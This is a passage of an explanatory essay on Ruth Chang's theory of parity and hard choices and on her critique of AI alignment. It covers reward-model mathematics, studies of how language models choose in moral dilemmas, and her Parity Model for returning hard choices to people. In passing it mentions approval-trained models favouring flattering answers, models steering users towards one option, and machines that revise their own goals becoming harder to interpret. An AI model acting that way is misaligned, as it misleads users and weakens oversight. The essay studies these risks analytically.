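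Chang could reply that flipping a coin is acceptable here only for extrinsic reasons, because a holiday isn't worth an evening of agonising. Something would still count against flipping the coin, but convenience would outweigh it. This reply is consistent, but it makes the test hard to apply, since a defender can cite convenience to explain almost any coin flip that seems harmless.

Chang's earlier work also favours Wang. Her 2009 paper compares choosing between careers with choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner. She says that it seems perfectly appropriate to choose a dinner arbitrarily, even though the reasons have the same structure in both cases. The difference is that careers usually help to make people who they are, while dinners do not, except perhaps for a chef. If so, whether tossing a coin is appropriate depends partly on what the choice means to the chooser,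 not only on how the options relate. Drifting raises a similar difficulty. If Clare may rationally enter law because it is the path of least resistance, it is hard to see why she may not enter it on the toss of a coin.

So Wang's example seems to show that "never" is too strong. But it does not show that commitment is impossible in small choices, because a traveller who cared enough about Gaudí could still commit to Barcelona.

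### Whether people can create reasons

Chang agrees with Bratman that intending to do something cannot give you a reason to do it. Why, then, should willing a fact to be a reason make it one? Both look like bootstrapping, in which people create a justification just by their own say-so. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious.

Chang replies in part that the power is limited. You cannot will yourself a sufficient reason to cut off your thumb, because your given reasons against it are decisive. She also suggests that a limited power is easier to believe in than an unlimited one. Her analogy is a poor artist who could not paint a beautiful forest on blank paper but might manage it by colouring in a master's outline. This makes the power less alarming, but does not show that anyone has it.

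Chang's main argument that willing can create reasons comes from personal relationships. Once you have committed to a partner, you may have a reason to empty his bedpan when the nurses are busy, or even to give him a kidney, that you would not have for a casual acquaintance. Chang thinks the commitment explains this reason, and argues that no background principle could. Under such a principle, you would have a reason if you willed his need to be one, but your willing would not create it. You would therefore have to attempt something impossible to get the reason. She concludes that the willing itself must be the source.

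An opponent can reject the first step. Samuel Scheffler, for example, thinks the reasons people have in relationships come from the value of those relationships, which depends partly on the participants valuing them. Chang agrees about some of these reasons but thinks his account leaves out those that come from commitment. Her argument also seems weaker for careers than for relationships. A devoted partner plausibly has special reasons, but it is much less obvious that Clare gains a new reason when she settles on philosophy, since she may only have made up her mind.

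Even if Clare has the power, she has no reason to use it for philosophy rather than law, so her commitment may look arbitrary. Chang accepts that reasons do not guide it. She thinks asking why Clare willed this fact and not another to be a reason is as misguided as asking what reason you had to give "glig" its meaning. Reasons can still bear on whether to commit at all, since it may be good for Clare to take control of her life instead of leaving it to a coin flip.

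Chang adds that this kind of arbitrariness is objectionable only if it justifies objectionable conduct. On Christine Korsgaard's Kantian view, all practical reasons come from the will. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a mafioso could then will himself a reason to shoot his rival's kneecaps. In 2009 Chang replied that the mafioso cannot create such a reason, because his given reasons forbid the shooting. By 2013 she allowed that he might create some reason, though never enough to justify it. Either answer deals with the mafioso, but Clare's case is harder. Chang says that Clare discovered, by trying law, that she could not commit to it. If there was something to discover, perhaps facts about Clare already favoured philosophy, and she had given reasons she had not yet noticed. If there was not, it is harder to say how a commitment differs from a mental coin toss. Chang would answer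 that the will, unlike a coin, is the person's own agency.

On Raz's rival view, reasons often leave several options eligible, and the will selects among them without needing to create reasons. If Raz means that willing an option gives you most reason to choose it, Chang objects that he counts a reason twice, the same complaint she made about the pear and the banana. Willing an option also doesn't always add weight to it. Suppose you must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and your reasons favour neither. Willing the stranger's suffering might make that option worse. But Raz may mean only that the will leads you to choose one of the eligible options. Chang objects that this doesn't explain how you could have most reason to choose it. A defender of Raz can reply that you don't have most reason to choose it, and don't need to.

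That defender still has to explain why people keep deliberating about careers after they have weighed everything. Wang suggests one explanation, agreeing with Chang that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but describing this as forming a preference they previously lacked, by moderating their desires and reconsidering their ends. Clare's further thought would then have a purpose, and her later choices could fit together, without any will-based reasons. The views differ most clearly if Clare takes the law job while she is still committed to philosophy. Chang can say that Clare has acted against the balance of her reasons, while on the rival view Clare has only failed to follow through on a decision.

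## Her case that AI design misrepresents human values

Chang thinks that an AI system built in the usual way could not represent Clare's choice. It would rank law above, below or exactly equal to philosophy, leaving nothing for Clare to settle by committing herself. Chang has made this criticism to general audiences since 2021, and its form has changed over that time.

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, an essay for the *New Statesman*, begins with the value alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to respect and conform to human values. On her account, researchers have seen it as a problem of uncertainty: if we understood our values better, we could program AI to promote them. She replies that if our values do not fit the architecture of AI at all, even an omniscient God could not build a machine that is faithful to them. She finds three false assumptions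 in current design:

1. Values come in common units, like inches or grams. But no scale measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn child.
2. Either one option is better or the two are equally good, in which case we can flip a coin. This leaves out parity.
3. The values in a choice are "out there" to be found. Chang thinks we partly create them by choosing, as when one person gives up fancy meals for art and another accepts drudgery for a big house and garden.

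When Chang spoke at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2025, she described two mistakes instead of the earlier three assumptions. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the first is to pursue values through non-evaluative proxies, and the second is to assume trichotomy when trading values off against each other. She had dropped the complaint about units and moved the point about creating values into her account of what people do in hard choices.

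She also claims that better engineering within the current design will not help. In her abstract for a talk at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, she says that no amount of data scrubbing, prompt engineering or training on human feedback can achieve alignment. According to the McCusker Institute's abstract of her talk at the Australian National University, the reason is that existing strategies assume a system facing options A and B must select A, select B or choose arbitrarily. Examples of badly behaved systems cannot establish that alignment is impossible within the current design.

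### Proxies for values

In Chang's hiring example, an employer wants the best candidate. As a proxy, an algorithm looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees. Resemblance is non-evaluative, since we can describe it without saying whether anyone is good at anything. The algorithm may then mark down applicants only because they differ demographically from current employees.

Few people who build such systems would deny that this is a bad proxy. Chang claims that every non-evaluative proxy must fail if we use it across a wide enough range of circumstances. Some moral philosophers have a general argument for claims like this. Kind acts, which include both telling a hard truth and keeping quiet about one, may have nothing in common except that they are kind. If so, no description in other terms will pick out all and only the kind acts. Even then, a proxy might come close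 enough for a particular job, so the argument better supports the claim that no such proxy works everywhere than the claim that one will fail at that job.

The education technologist Stephen Downes objects that Chang misunderstands how AI acquires values. He points out that a deep learning system picks up values from the examples in its data, whatever its designers tell it, so it learns our actual values, not idealised ones. He thinks this makes it conflicted and dangerous, "just like humans". His objection is a good reply to anyone who imagines programmers typing in a list of values, but it is less effective against Chang's third assumption, because a record of what people chose does not show why they chose it. As Wang points out, a traveller's booking of Lisbon over Barcelona looks the same whether she prefers Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then deliberated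 her way to a preference.

Downes's objection also raises a question about the first mistake, namely whether the human judgements developers use to train a system are proxies too. In one sense they are, because the system learns to predict which answer a rater will approve. A judgement that one answer is better than another has evaluative content, unlike the resemblance between two CVs. But the rater's approval is a psychological fact, and a rater may approve an answer that isn't good, for instance because it is flattering.

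However, children also learn what kindness is partly from what adults call kind, so if relying on such evidence is a mistake, people make it too. Chang needs to distinguish between using judgements as evidence about value, which a learner can later correct, and making approval itself the goal. Her criticism applies to training that makes approval the goal, but it does not show that nobody could learn about values from human judgements.

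### One number per option

The case against trichotomy is more precise because the mathematics is simple. A reward function gives each outcome one number, and engineers train or build a system to maximise that number. Suppose someone can rank a finite list of options completely, so that of any two, at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose the ranking is also transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Each option's score can then be the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as.

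If A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A is better than B, A's score is higher, because it includes A itself and B's does not. The scores therefore reproduce the ranking exactly. Conversely, any assignment of numbers gives a ranking that obeys trichotomy, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

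Parity does not fit, for the same reason as in the small-improvement argument. If careers on a par had the same score, the two legal careers would have the same score, even though one is better.

This does not show that the complaint about common units is right, since scores like these only give a ranking. Many systems need more than a ranking. Reinforcement learning systems, for example, add up rewards over time and average them over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so the size of the differences between rewards matters. But an engineer can use such numbers to set trade-offs without believing that they measure amounts of a single quantity called value.

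Developers of language models use scores of this kind in preference training. They ask people to choose between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. As Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, such reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula:

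P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and P is the probability that a person chooses A. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 0.5. The formula has no separate value for parity, and a probability of 0.5 can also mean that half of the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.

An invented example shows what happens to parity in the fitting. Suppose people split evenly between law and philosophy, and still split evenly when law pays $1,000 more, while 95 per cent prefer the better-paid legal career to the original. If each pair comes up equally often, the scores that fit best give these probabilities:

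| Comparison | People's choices | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law over original law | 95% | 79% |
| Better-paid law over philosophy | 50% | 66% |
| Philosophy over original law | 50% | 66% |

The choices follow the pattern of the small-improvement argument, but the fitted scores put philosophy between the two legal careers, as if an extra $1,000 were enough to make law better than philosophy.

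One remedy is to let people say that they cannot decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forced comparisons hide the difference between conflict and indifference. Someone choosing between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers is conflicted, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag is indifferent. The standard formula treats both states as noise. In their simulations, a learner that received reports of indecision could learn a person's preferences from considerably fewer questions.

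Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties, but a tie is not the same as parity. If we record a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than some margin, we can represent Clare's case by scoring philosophy midway between the two legal careers. But this method fails when the philosophical career is also slightly improved. L and P are the scores of the original legal and philosophical careers, and L⁺ and P⁺ are the scores of the improved ones. Each improved career is better than its original, so L⁺ − L and P⁺ − P both exceed the margin, and their sum exceeds two margins. But neither improved career is better than the other original, so L⁺ − P and P⁺ − L are each at most one margin, and their sum is at most two. The two sums are equal, so no scores can meet all these conditions.

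So Chang is right that a single score cannot represent parity, if parity exists. That doesn't mean a computer can't represent it, since a program can store a list that labels some pairs "better" and others "on a par" as easily as it can store a list of scores.

### Uncertainty about the right values

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed machines that are uncertain about their goals and learn them by observing people. Chang calls this "an ingenious hack" but thinks it does not address the basic problem.

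Suppose a machine that advises Clare considers two reward functions. One gives more weight to income and ranks law first, while the other gives more weight to intellectual excitement and ranks philosophy first. The machine assigns a probability to each function and revises it as it observes her. Each function still ranks every pair of careers. If the machine maximises expected reward, it multiplies each function's score for a career by that function's probability and adds the results, which again gives each career a single number.

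The machine is uncertain which function is correct. If the careers are on a par, neither is, however much Clare knows about her values. The machine might still behave well, since it may have good reason to ask Clare before acting while it is uncertain. If she commits to philosophy, it can also learn from her later choices that she now turns down better legal jobs. But it asks because it expects her to have information it lacks, so it would have no reason to wait once it was confident that it could predict her answer. On Chang's view it should still wait, because a commitment that is only predicted creates no reasons.

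### Listing the options that nothing beats

Another approach keeps several objectives separate instead of combining them into a single score. Wang compares it with ordinary optimisation. A self-driving car's planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use into one weighted score, using weights that engineers tune on test scenarios, and then picks the path with the best score. Hard choices never arise in such a planner because the weights have already settled every trade-off.

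The alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is better on one objective and no worse on the rest. Wang's example is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sending livers further lets sicker patients anywhere in the country receive them, but it takes longer and puts the organ at risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, used the Pareto rule to discard the worse ones, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

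Wang argues that this sorting doesn't identify hard choices by itself, because options can survive it for different reasons. If one objective is saving lives and the other is eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both survive, yet nobody finds that choice hard. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges can also both be undominated, whether someone likes them equally or finds them hard to compare. The surviving options are therefore only candidates for hard choices, and something else has to determine which choices are hard.

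Measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options does not help either, because a system that gives each of two actions a 50 per cent chance may lack information, or the actions may be equally good.

Wang's conclusion covers only systems that choose by optimising, and he criticises Chang for not saying which kind of AI she means. Her argument clearly applies to a planner or a program that ranks job applicants, but it is harder to apply to language models.

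### What language models do with hard choices

If Clare asks a current language model whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, it can reply that neither career is better, describe what each offers, and suggest that she consider which she could stand behind. Training with a reward function does not prevent this. The reward function in preference training ranks responses, not careers, and a response describing the choice as hard can score higher than one recommending law. A model can therefore be trained on rankings that assume trichotomy and still give advice that does not. Chang could answer that two responses may themselves be on a par, one kinder and the other franker, and that training forces a ranking there. This objection is fair, but it is narrower than the claim that these models cannot handle hard choices at all.

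Wang has a different reason for thinking the advice doesn't count. A language model that recommends Lisbon is predicting what text should come next rather than weighing seafood against architecture for itself, so it is at most playing the part of someone who chooses. But developers now let such models act as well as advise, so it matters how they choose.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to give a single kidney to one of two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The 14 scenarios and the human answers came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2020), which used kidney allocation because algorithms already influence it and it raises hard ethical questions. Across the scenarios, 17.31 per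 cent of human answers went against the majority. For eight of the models, the figure was between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent.

The experimenters then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it in most of the scenarios. The models hardly ever did, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Training four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people made them choose the coin more often, but over 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

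These results suggest that the models were too decisive, which fits Chang's worry. But choosing a coin flip is a poor test of recognising parity, since Chang rejects coin flips in hard choices. Someone who recognised two patients as on a par might refuse the coin flip and commit to one of them. A model can also choose the coin flip for no good reason. When the experimenters removed the earlier questions from the conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose it in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank.

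Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested consistency rather than indecision. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' bodies, at six levels of severity. There were 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and order of presentation. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the acts agreed with the model's more likely answer in every pair. The model gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 8 sets. Swapping which act came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

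By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that as models become more capable, their choices across many scenarios better fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score. If that holds, training pushes models towards the complete ranking that Chang objects to. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because pooling a model's choices can create an orderly ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all its sets, four of the five models had a neat overall ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the model's separate sets. They also switched off the models' reasoning and read the answer from the first word, so models that think before answering may be more consistent.

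Inconsistency is not a sign of parity. Chang holds that "better than" is transitive, so if a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one of those rankings is wrong on her view too. In an experiment, Chawla and colleagues found cycles of this kind that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. The cycles appeared both in moral dilemmas and when models compared the populations of American cities. Parity cannot explain the city cycles, because one city's population must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.

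A better test would be to ask language models Messerli and Reuter's questions about small improvements, with "I can't tell" as an added option that their human participants did not have. A model could pass by imitating how philosophers write about such cases, but a failure would be much better evidence for Chang than the coin flips are.

### How much would go wrong

In a February 2026 interview with *Cherwell*, an Oxford student newspaper, Chang predicted that if we continue on the present path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". The interviewer objected that an AI which ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases, and that most cases are easy. Chang replied by comparing this to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, but a child who always obeyed would become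 the person her parents wanted and give up some of her own rational agency.

Chang's reply changes what "misalignment" means. The interviewer was asking how often the machine would choose badly, but Chang describes a loss that occurs even when it chooses an option as eligible as any other. She does not argue that the machine would get the easy cases wrong. The loss is easier to see in a choice of career than in a car's choice between two safe paths, because passengers don't want to express themselves through the car's path.

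Chang told the interviewer that if models could not represent equality, we would obviously change their structure, and that we should do the same for parity. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a machine that always names one of two equally good options does no harm. If leaving out parity is worse, it must be because a person could have made one of the options better for herself by committing to it. Her case against AI design therefore depends on her account of commitment as well as on parity. Someone who accepts parity but doubts that people can create reasons by committing has much less cause to worry about a machine that picks one option.

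Wang adds that ordinary computer programs have made choices for people for decades without recognising hard ones, and that nobody complained. He concedes that AI makes the problem more pressing because it is more general and works with less supervision.

Scale may matter too. If a thousand employers each chose between the same two candidates, who were on a par, they would probably not all choose the same one. If they all used the same scoring system, they would all reject the same candidate over a difference too small to justify it. This harm does not depend on will-based reasons, so it may be the most persuasive version of Chang's worry for people who reject her theory of the will. But picking at random between candidates with close scores would largely remove the harm, and Chang would not accept that as a solution.

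## Her proposal: AI that returns hard choices to people

Chang's proposal is for machines that make choices on people's behalf. When such a machine reaches a hard choice, she wants it to stop and ask a person instead of picking at random. In *Human in the Loop!*, she considers a stricter rule that some technologists favour, under which AI may inform a human decision but never replace it. A career app could then report how often people with a similar psychological profile have succeeded in law and in graphic design, but the user would decide. She doubts that any government could enforce the rule worldwide. It also comes too late, because algorithms already choose the news people read and determine who qualifies for a mortgage.

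Engineers already have several ways of keeping a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon may need a soldier to launch it, or may let a soldier abort its attack. A program that is uncertain about its reward function can observe people or interact with them, and in some systems a person enters the weights for the different factors. Chang would let the structure of the choice determine when a person steps in. If the options are on a par, the machine should "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes her.

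### From criteria to commitment

Chang calls her design the Parity Model, and her usual example is hiring. Developers first give the machine evaluative criteria, such as productivity, reliability and moral goodness, instead of a proxy such as resemblance to current staff. In *The Parity Model*, a page by Oxford's Faculty of Law, she suggests that traditional rule-based AI might work well here, because people can program the criteria into it.

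The machine then compares the candidates. It has four possible outputs, which are that one candidate is better, that one is worse, that they are equally good, or "hard choice". If the output is "hard choice", the hiring committee takes over and works out which values matter most in this appointment. Its members may commit to one of those values or drift into choosing somebody. Their response settles the appointment and changes the algorithm, which affects how the machine ranks later candidates.

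Chang thinks AI of this kind would have to be "small AI". Cheng reports that she means specialised systems that developers divide by normative problem rather than by practical task. Shortlisting surgeons and shortlisting novelists for a prize might be the same practical task, but the values at stake are so different that they would presumably need separate systems. It is unclear how developers would tell one normative problem from another.

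### A worked example

The following example is the writer's own. A committee scores candidates for productivity and teamwork. Candidate A gets 9 and 4, and candidate B gets 5 and 8. If productivity has weight w and teamwork has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

These totals are equal at w = 0.5. An ordinary ranking program needs one exact weight, and puts A first if that weight is above 0.5 and B first if it is below. Suppose instead that the committee accepts every weight from 0.35 to 0.65. The program now ranks a candidate first only if that candidate wins at every acceptable weight, and it flags a hard choice if the winner changes within the range. We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the totals change at a constant rate as w rises.

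| Candidate (productivity, teamwork) | Total at w = 0.35 | Total at w = 0.55 | Total at w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4) | 5.75 | 6.75 | 7.25 |
| Improved A (9.2, 4.2) | 5.95 | 6.95 | 7.45 |
| B (5, 8) | 6.95 | 6.35 | 6.05 |
| C (6, 5) | 5.35 | 5.55 | 5.65 |
| D (5, 6) | 5.65 | 5.45 | 5.35 |

B wins at a weight of 0.35 and A wins at 0.65, so the program flags the pair. It still flags the pair when A improves to (9.2, 4.2), even though the improved A beats the original at every weight. This is the pattern of the small-improvement argument. A bigger change would remove the flag. If B lost more than 1.2 points on each score, A would win at every weight from 0.35 to 0.65.

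Now suppose the committee commits to productivity, and the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. A now beats B across the whole range, and C beats D, a pair the program would have flagged before. The committee's response to one hard choice has changed the ranking of two people it has never discussed. Chang wants this result if the members really did commit to productivity. But if they only drifted into appointing A, the program should not have narrowed the range, and its ranking of C above D misstates their values.

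Chang does not define parity by ranges of weights, and the two approaches may classify some pairs of options differently. C and D differ by only one point on each criterion, whereas her examples of parity involve options that differ greatly in kind. The committee also avoids choosing an arbitrary weight, but it has to choose arbitrary limits for the range. Because those limits are exact, raising both of A's scores by 1.21 points would settle the original choice, while raising them by 1.19 would not.

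Wang explores one such mechanism, which he calls an ensemble. It contains several reward models with slightly different weights, and treats a choice as hard when they rank different options highest. He bases it on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. He has not built or tested it, and expects it to take more time and computation than ordinary optimisation.

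Wang also argues for such a mechanism without relying on Chang's theory of the will. Even if all ethicists agreed with certainty about which values matter, they might also agree that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct. A system that needs exact weights could not accurately reflect that judgement. Wang calls this the blockage problem because it blocks attempts to align AI with almost any theory on which several values matter.

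### Why a prediction is not enough

A program that had observed the committee for years might correctly predict that its members would commit to productivity. It could then narrow the range at once, without a meeting. According to Cheng, Chang replies that what people do in hard choices helps determine what values they have from then on. Until the members commit, they have no will-based reason to rank C above D.

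This argument is more convincing for a marriage than for a hiring committee. An employer might be content with a program that guessed its priorities and allowed corrections. Chang's design could partly accommodate this by showing committee members the predicted commitment and asking them to confirm it. But busy people tend to accept defaults, and someone who clicks "confirm" because it is easiest has drifted into the choice without committing to it.

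The program must also find out which of the two happened, and the appointment of A looks the same either way. It could ask, but Chang holds that people can commit without being conscious of it, so their answers may be wrong. They might also have committed to A as a future colleague rather than to productivity in general, in which case the ranking of C and D should not change. And since people can withdraw a commitment at any time, the program would need to check now and then whether old commitments still hold. All of this is possible, but it makes the last step of the design much harder than adding a fourth output.

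### The Oxford project

Chang and Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, lead "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", a project to build such systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists it among 20 projects, chosen from over 300 applications, that received seed grants of up to £200,000 for 12 months of work. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, helped run the competition.

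The team also includes the engineers Luigi Bonassi, James Wilson of Dyson and Lukang Guo, the benchmarking expert Oishi Deb, Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind, and the logician and philosopher Kit Fine. They are working with simplified "toy" models. One strand concerns recruitment, as described above, and another is a prototype app that uses a large language model to help people with personal choices. The user describes a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and tries to get the user to make a commitment that could resolve it.

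A separate project, still at an early stage, would give senior American and British military commanders personalised algorithms that recognise hard choices in war games and in the field. The algorithms would help commanders work through these choices using values instead of preferences or command protocols. The researchers also hope to find out how military decisions differ between the two countries. Bryce Goodman, a philosopher who is Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Defense, leads the work with Chang, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Ryan Lowe and Aaron "Blair" Wilcox of the Army War College.

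Searches in December 2026 found no published results from the Parity Model project, so it is unclear how well its tools recognise hard choices or whether they help people make better decisions. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes describes the aim as "decision-support AI". Such tools have a person in charge from the start, so even good results would provide little evidence about the machines discussed in Chang's chapter, which act unless something stops them.

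Chang told *Cherwell* that the remedy would be expensive and would require fundamentally rewiring the models' architecture. This seems too pessimistic for a rule-based recruitment tool, since the program in the worked example is an ordinary scoring program with a range of weights and a rule about unanimity. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a large language model.

### Recognising a hard choice

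Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that parity would be difficult for a machine to learn because it is not transitive. A system can learn how tall each person is and work out who is taller. But if parity between two items does not follow from facts about each one alone, the training data must label pairs, such as the 4,950 pairs among a hundred applicants, and the dataset becomes hugely complex.

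The worked example suggests a way round this. The program stores two scores for each candidate and one range for all of them, and the intransitive pattern follows without any labels for pairs. However, somebody must first supply the scores, and Laitinen and Sahlgren's second argument is that differences in value do not follow descriptive differences in any simple way. A tenth car is worth less to its owner than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worth nothing. Twice as many sales need not make somebody twice as good an employee. Adding up weighted scores may also be wrong, since brilliant work may be no use from a person nobody can work with. They point out that machines would face these difficulties even if there were no parity.

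Another problem with the app is that a language model can call a choice hard without treating it as hard. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models moral dilemmas, including tragic trade-offs, where every option sacrifices something morally important. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, the models described the trade-offs as difficult. Yet in nearly 87 per cent of trials all four chose the same option, consistently putting worker safety ahead of goods such as environmental protection or vocational training. In earlier research, undecided people chose roughly at random.

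The models' consistency does not prove that they were wrong, since a person committed to worker safety would be consistent too. But the users of these models had made no such commitment. An app built on a model that consistently favours one side might tell Clare that her choice is hard, then steer her towards law while going through the values at stake. The developers would need to test how the app affects people's choices as well as whether it labels those choices correctly.

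Wang doubts that training on human labels would solve this. People would have to say whether two options were incommensurable, equally good or just hard to assess, and few people are used to drawing those distinctions. Experts could do it, but then a small and unrepresentative group would decide which choices the rest of us find hard. The small-improvement questions that Messerli and Reuter used may help, because participants can answer them without knowing the terminology. But researchers still couldn't use the answers to distinguish parity from ignorance.

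### Whose choice it is

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from parity than Chang does. He argues that machine learning needs a single score to optimise, which a hard choice cannot provide. He concludes that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices. In his main example, the hard choice comes before a hiring algorithm compares any candidates, when its designers must decide what would make it fair to men and women.

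An invented case shows why they cannot simply ask for every kind of fairness. Suppose half of the male applicants are qualified and 30 per cent of the female ones. One definition, equalised odds, requires the algorithm to accept the same share of qualified people, t, from each sex, and the same share of unqualified people, f. It then accepts 0.5t + 0.5f of the men and 0.3t + 0.7f of the women. Another definition, demographic parity, requires those two totals to be equal, which happens only if t = f. The algorithm can therefore satisfy both definitions only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which defeats its purpose. (Demographic parity has nothing to do with Chang's relation.)

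Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one. The conflict between definitions doesn't establish that they are on a par, because two definitions can be incompatible even when one is clearly better for a particular job, or when people are unsure which is better. His claim that only people can commit is also too strong if it means that no machine could produce an answer. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, accepts most of Chang's theory but says that an algorithm to decide hard choices would be easy to write, and that people who used it would lose the power to shape who they are. Understood this way, Goodman's limit is no objection to the Parity Model, which leaves hard choices to people. But he does raise a difficulty for the model when he says there is no obvious way to tell in advance where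 hard choices will arise.

Returning hard choices to people raises the question of which people should decide. Chang's account of commitment is about individuals, who can create will-based reasons only for themselves. On a committee, two members might commit to productivity and two to teamwork. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt her idea to groups with different interests and unequal power. They treat disputes about whether an AI system is safe as a form of vagueness that mathematics cannot resolve. They argue that developers should settle these disputes with the people affected, through channels that let them object while the system is being designed, trained and used. They think learning people's preferences is not enough, because people must also be able to reject the terms on which the system was built.

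In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) discuss Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low for such a risky task. Putting a police officer in the loop would not settle where the threshold should be, because an officer who commits to catching suspects isn't the one who suffers from a false match.

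This is a good reason to involve more people than the user, but it has little to do with parity. If half a committee is sure that A is better and the other half is sure that B is, the committee has to resolve a disagreement, but no member faces a hard choice. Dobbe and colleagues say they adopt parity as a lens, not as the superior philosophical position, and their procedure would be just as useful if Chang were wrong about parity.

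### When asking a person does not help

Wang objects that returning hard choices to people often defeats the purpose of automation. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would be dangerous. He thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. The objection is strong against a general rule that machines must halt, but weaker against the recruitment tool, since a committee has time to decide.

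For fast decisions, Chang could ask people to commit in advance. A passenger might choose comfort over speed before setting off. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that a robot with such settings will still meet new hard cases, because a commitment to P over R does not settle what to do when R improves. This happens in the worked example if both of B's scores rise by 0.8 points after the committee has committed to productivity. B then wins at a weight of 0.55 and A wins at 0.65, so the choice is hard again. But a commitment that only narrows the range of weights cannot make an easy choice hard, since a candidate who wins at every weight in the wider range also wins at every weight in the narrower one. Advance commitments could therefore reduce interruptions but not end them.

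Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers can make the commitments for everyone else. A designer who programs a robot always to prefer P exercises power, as does someone who builds a faulty voting machine, but neither makes the decision that belonged to the users or the voters. The robot cannot make that decision either, because it lacks the relevant kind of will or personal authority. One remaining option is for a delivery robot to stop and phone its user, which is a small-scale example of Chang's proposal. They think another approach deserves a closer look, in which the robot treats all the options as good enough, flips a coin and continues. This seems obviously sensible for a choice between two delivery routes, and Chang's best reply is that the robot may do it for convenience.

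Wang considers a more ambitious alternative, in which machines resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives, somewhat as people reconsider their ends. He says no known technology allows this with anything like human autonomy, and that it might be dangerous anyway, because a machine that can change its goals may change them for the worse and become harder to interpret. But it might make sense to hold such a machine accountable for its choice, which is more difficult if it chose at random. Chang could also object that even if a machine could commit, it would create reasons only for itself, and Clare would still have to decide whether to be a lawyer.

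People may also be bad at the role Chang gives them. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people who work with decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice when it would help most. He concludes that they should sometimes commit in advance to following that advice, and that others may impose this commitment if they do not.

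The argument concerns decisions that the machine's advice would improve, but in a hard choice there is no better option for the machine to recommend. Chang's design has an advantage here, because the machine flags hard choices and people need not notice them unaided. But the machine would have to distinguish hard choices from merely uncertain ones. If it presented an uncertain diagnosis to an overconfident doctor as a matter for commitment, the patient could be worse off than with no human in the loop. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes, and should not be a way of deflecting accountability for what the system does.

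### If hard choices are not cases of parity

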